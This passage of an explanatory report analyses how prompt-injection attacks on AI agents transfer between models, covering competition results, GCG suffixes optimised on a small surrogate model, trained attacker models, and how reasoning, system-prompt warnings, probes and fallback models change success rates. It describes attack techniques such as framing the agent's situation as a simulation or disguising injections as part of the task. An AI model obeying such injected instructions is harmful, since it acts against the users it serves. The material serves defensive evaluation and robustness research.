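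There is less evidence that attacks transfer especially well between particular pairs of models. Attacks crafted on Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the only ones from another model to succeed more than 10% of the time on Opus. Weaknesses shared by Anthropic's models don't seem to explain this, since attacks crafted on Haiku, also from Anthropic, didn't reach 10%. Sonnet's attacks may have been stronger, because Sonnet was harder to beat than Haiku.

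Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking is harder to explain with a single scale of robustness. Attacks in the competition succeeded against it more often than against any other model, but only 45% of the replayed attacks worked on it, fewer than on Qwen3 VL or Nova 1 Premier. Gemini was especially weak when operating a computer through its screen, where 16.2% of the original attempts succeeded. The replayed set had a different mix of attacks, so a model with one serious weakness could easily swap ranks with a model that had several moderate ones.

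### Limits of the competition data

Some attacks in the matrix may have been developed on models other than the one they are listed under. Participants could choose which model to attack and reuse ideas that had worked elsewhere, so someone may have developed an attack on several easier models before trying it on Opus. The matrix would list it as an Opus attack, although its source was closer to an ensemble of models. This could make attacks on robust models look more transferable than they would if they had been developed on those models alone.

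Many of the attacks were also closely related. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the agent's situation as a simulation, and together these worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The 44 attacks on Opus therefore probably amount to fewer than 44 independent observations. Even 44 independent attacks would give a margin of error of about 15 percentage points on a rate of 50%.

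Replaying each attack only once adds more noise. Attacks often failed when replayed on the same model they had succeeded against, so a transfer rate of 50% may be close to the highest one could expect.

Participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker usually wouldn't have this information. The organizers also turned reasoning off by default, so the results may not apply to the same models when they reason before acting.

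### Capability and training against injection

More capable models in the competition were only slightly more robust. The correlation between attack success and score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, was −0.31 (p = 0.3). With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.73 to 0.29, so capability may still have a substantial effect.

The competition shows that capability alone doesn't determine how well a model resists attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Within the Claude family, however, robustness rose with capability, from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus. The organizers conclude that a developer's training recipe matters more than capability. This is plausible, but the recipes are mostly secret, so the competition can't show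 which part of the training made the difference.

Meta used preference optimization to train SecAlign 70B, one of the models in the competition, to ignore instructions in the material it reads. The organizers still collected 217 successful attacks on it. Given their limit of nine per scenario, participants must have succeeded against it in at least 25 scenarios, compared with 13 for Opus. The training may still have helped, since the competition didn't include the same model without it. But the results do show that preference optimization against prompt injection is not enough to make a model as robust as the best general-purpose ones.

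Attacks have also succeeded against SecOPD, a later defense of this type that trains models to resist attackers who adapt to them (*Climbing the Hill*, 2026).

### Suffixes from a small open model

Competition attacks are mostly written by people, and nobody controlled which models they had been tried on. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) ran a more controlled test of transfer from one surrogate model. They used GCG on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to find 15 tokens to place before an injected instruction and 15 to place after it. They then tested the same tokens on seven other models without further optimization.

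The agents worked in simulated offices, banks and similar settings, and a program checked whether they had carried out the attacker's instruction. The table separates attacks optimized for one task from "universal" ones optimized over many tasks.

| Target | Attacks for one task | Universal attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the surrogate) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
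| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Model size made less difference than model family. Going from 32 to 235 billion parameters lowered the success of universal attacks by about six points and barely affected other attacks. The 235-billion-parameter model has a different architecture, which activates only part of the network for each token, so even this small change may not come from size.

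Hofer and colleagues selected 20 task pairs on which the attacks had already worked on the surrogate, Qwen3-4B, so the surrogate's own rates are not a fair baseline. Some of the drop from the surrogate to the larger Qwen models would appear even if all of them were equally vulnerable.

Some of the success on the larger Qwen models may come from the attacker's plainly worded instruction, which the injected text includes along with the optimized tokens. On Qwen3-4B, the plain instruction alone succeeded about 25% of the time in one of the four settings and 20% in another, but almost never in the other two. Subtracting the plain instruction's success rate on each target would show how much of the optimization carried over.

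Because there was only one surrogate, the failure on other model families could come from the pairing of surrogate and target, from the target itself, or from both. For GPT-5, a second experiment suggests that the target is at least partly responsible. Hofer and colleagues had another language model write and refine injections in ordinary language while testing them on the target. These injections succeeded 45% of the time on Qwen3-4B but less than 5% of the time on GPT-5. Over four separate runs, however, the better version of this attack succeeded against GPT-5 at least once on 30% of the task pairs.

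GPT-5 often responded to an injection by asking the user for more details, which stopped the attack. The injections that worked on it tended to look like a normal part of the task, whereas Qwen3-4B often obeyed injections that bluntly claimed authority. That difference could help explain why attacks that work on weak models rarely work on strong ones.

An attack can also fail because the model isn't capable enough to do what the attacker wants. Attacks succeeded less often against Gemma3-4B than against Qwen3-4B, but Gemma3-4B was also worse at the user's legitimate tasks.

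The attacks failed almost completely on commercial models, whereas Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that GCG suffixes succeeded against several chatbots. The tasks differ, since an agent has to make a particular tool call with the right details, not just begin its reply by agreeing. Hofer and colleagues also note that optimizing on several surrogates at once might improve transfer.

### Newer models and newer attacks

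Developers have since released successors to many of the competition models, and Gray Swan has held further rounds. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), the safety report released with the model, gives results for 1,130 attacks from 28 new scenarios. The table shows how often an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
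| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

These attacks were chosen because they had transferred well to other models, so the figures don't measure how often an ordinary attack transfers. A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the second figure would be about 38%, so Sol must be much more vulnerable in some scenarios than in others.

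In September, Anthropic reported results for Claude Fable 5.1 on a larger set of 1,804 attacks. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% of the time against Opus 5, more than double Opus 5's rate in July. Both the attacks and the safeguards around Opus 5 had changed, so the rise doesn't mean the model itself became weaker. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust model from another developer, at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

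Anthropic left out models that participants had attacked during the competitions. Such models usually do worse on the resulting benchmark because people tailor attacks to the model they are attacking. A model therefore looks safer when the attacks were developed against other models, and the choice of benchmark can hide this pair effect. After the March competition, Gray Swan gave each laboratory the attacks on its own models, which could help the laboratory train a successor to resist similar ones.

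Training against attacks may improve resistance to some kinds of attack much more than others. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that had been very successful against earlier GPT models. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct prompt injections. But the two models had almost the same results on the transferred attacks in the table.

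The tests differ in both the source of the attacks and the route they take to the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports lower failure rates for attacks sent directly through the chat than for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content. GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore have learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack, or to handle one route better than another. Running GPT-Red and the competition attacks through the same tools would separate these two explanations.

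### Attackers that transfer

An attacker can also reuse a model trained to write attacks, which can produce new text for each target. *Climbing the Hill* trained such an attack model with reinforcement learning against one leading model. The attack model worked without further training against other leading models, including GPT-6 Luna.

Gray Swan's version, Shade, has exposed weaknesses that fixed attacks missed. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer models in the same scenarios. A stronger version of Shade, introduced with Fable 5.1, succeeded in 91% of attempts on Opus 5, while the 1,804 competition attacks had succeeded in only 0.4% of single attempts on that model.

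The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. Shade had practiced on the exact scenarios in the test, which an outside attacker couldn't do, and the competition attacks covered other kinds of task as well.

Training an attacker against Claude may also distort comparisons between developers. If an attacker has learned mainly what works on Claude, another company's model could look safer than it would against an attacker trained on that model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) advises caution in interpreting its Shade results for this reason.

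### Effects of reasoning

A model that reasons before acting may detect that an instruction doesn't fit the user's request, but the reasoning also gives an attacker more text to influence. The table compares attack success rates with and without reasoning, using attacks from several of the tests above.

| Model and attack | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, replayed competition attacks | 30% | 35% |
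| Qwen3-235B, universal suffixes | 22.3% | 29.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, stronger Shade, coding | 19.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, earlier Shade, coding | 7.0% | 17.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Shade, operating a computer | 7.1% | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser attacks | 31.5% | 17.8% |

Reasoning usually made models more resistant to attacks, but its effect on Opus 4.8 depended on the task. It more than halved the attack success rate in coding tasks but nearly doubled it in browser tasks. Whether a model reasons is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance unless one also knows the agent's task.

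The comparisons for Kimi and Qwen are less direct because their reasoning versions are separate models whose training may differ in other ways. The replayed set also included 211 attacks that had already succeeded against the reasoning version of Kimi, but none selected for succeeding against the non-reasoning version, so reasoning may help Kimi by more than five points.

### Filters, system prompts and substitute models

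A company that sells an agent may supplement the main model with a system prompt, filters on what the agent reads and does, and another model to take over certain requests. Any of these additions can stop an attack.

The system prompt alone can greatly change how often attacks succeed. *CounterSteer* (2026) replayed attacks that people had written against other models. When the system prompt included two warnings against injected instructions, 7.0% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 25.4% against the same model without the warnings. Either warning alone gave nearly as much protection as both. Differences in system prompts, such as those in Meade and colleagues' tests, can therefore be mistaken for differences in safety training.

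Filters can also hide differences between models. Anthropic uses probes that inspect tool outputs and flag likely injections before the model acts. The table shows their effect against the stronger version of Shade, with reasoning on.

| Model | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Without the probes, attacks succeed more than four times as often on Opus 5 as on the other model, but an outsider who could test only the protected versions would conclude that the two are about equally safe. A further layer that blocks dangerous actions can make the differences disappear. When Anthropic replayed browser attacks developed on Claude Opus 4.7 against newer models, they succeeded 2.6% of the time on Fable 5.1, 2.1% on Opus 5 and 0.3% on Sonnet 5. With both layers on, none succeeded on any of the three.

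A safeguard against one danger can increase another. When a filter for cybersecurity content flags a request to Fable 5.1 or Opus 5, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. In July, without this fallback, the earlier version of Shade succeeded in 0.56% of coding attempts on Opus 5. In September, with Opus 4.8 answering 57% of the requests, the rate was 2.68%. A stronger attacker is unlikely to explain the rise, because the success rate against Sonnet 5, which had no requests sent to another model in this test, was 0.3% both times.

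The stronger Shade succeeded in 57% of attempts against Fable 5.1, but every success came from a response by Opus 4.8, which answered the requests that the filter diverted from Fable 5.1. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This suggests that Fable 5.1 is much more robust than the 57% figure implies, but the filter didn't divide the requests at random. It may have sent the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8 and left the weaker ones for Fable 5.1.

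Outside testers may not know which model they have attacked. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, even professional testers couldn't easily tell whether Fable 5 or a lesser model had answered them. A replayed attack may also fail only because the company has patched its product.

In the March competition, the organizers avoided part of this problem by asking companies to turn their filters off. That may become harder because Anthropic now requires outside evaluators to keep its blocking filters on, and the rival models in its comparisons run on public services that may have their own filters.
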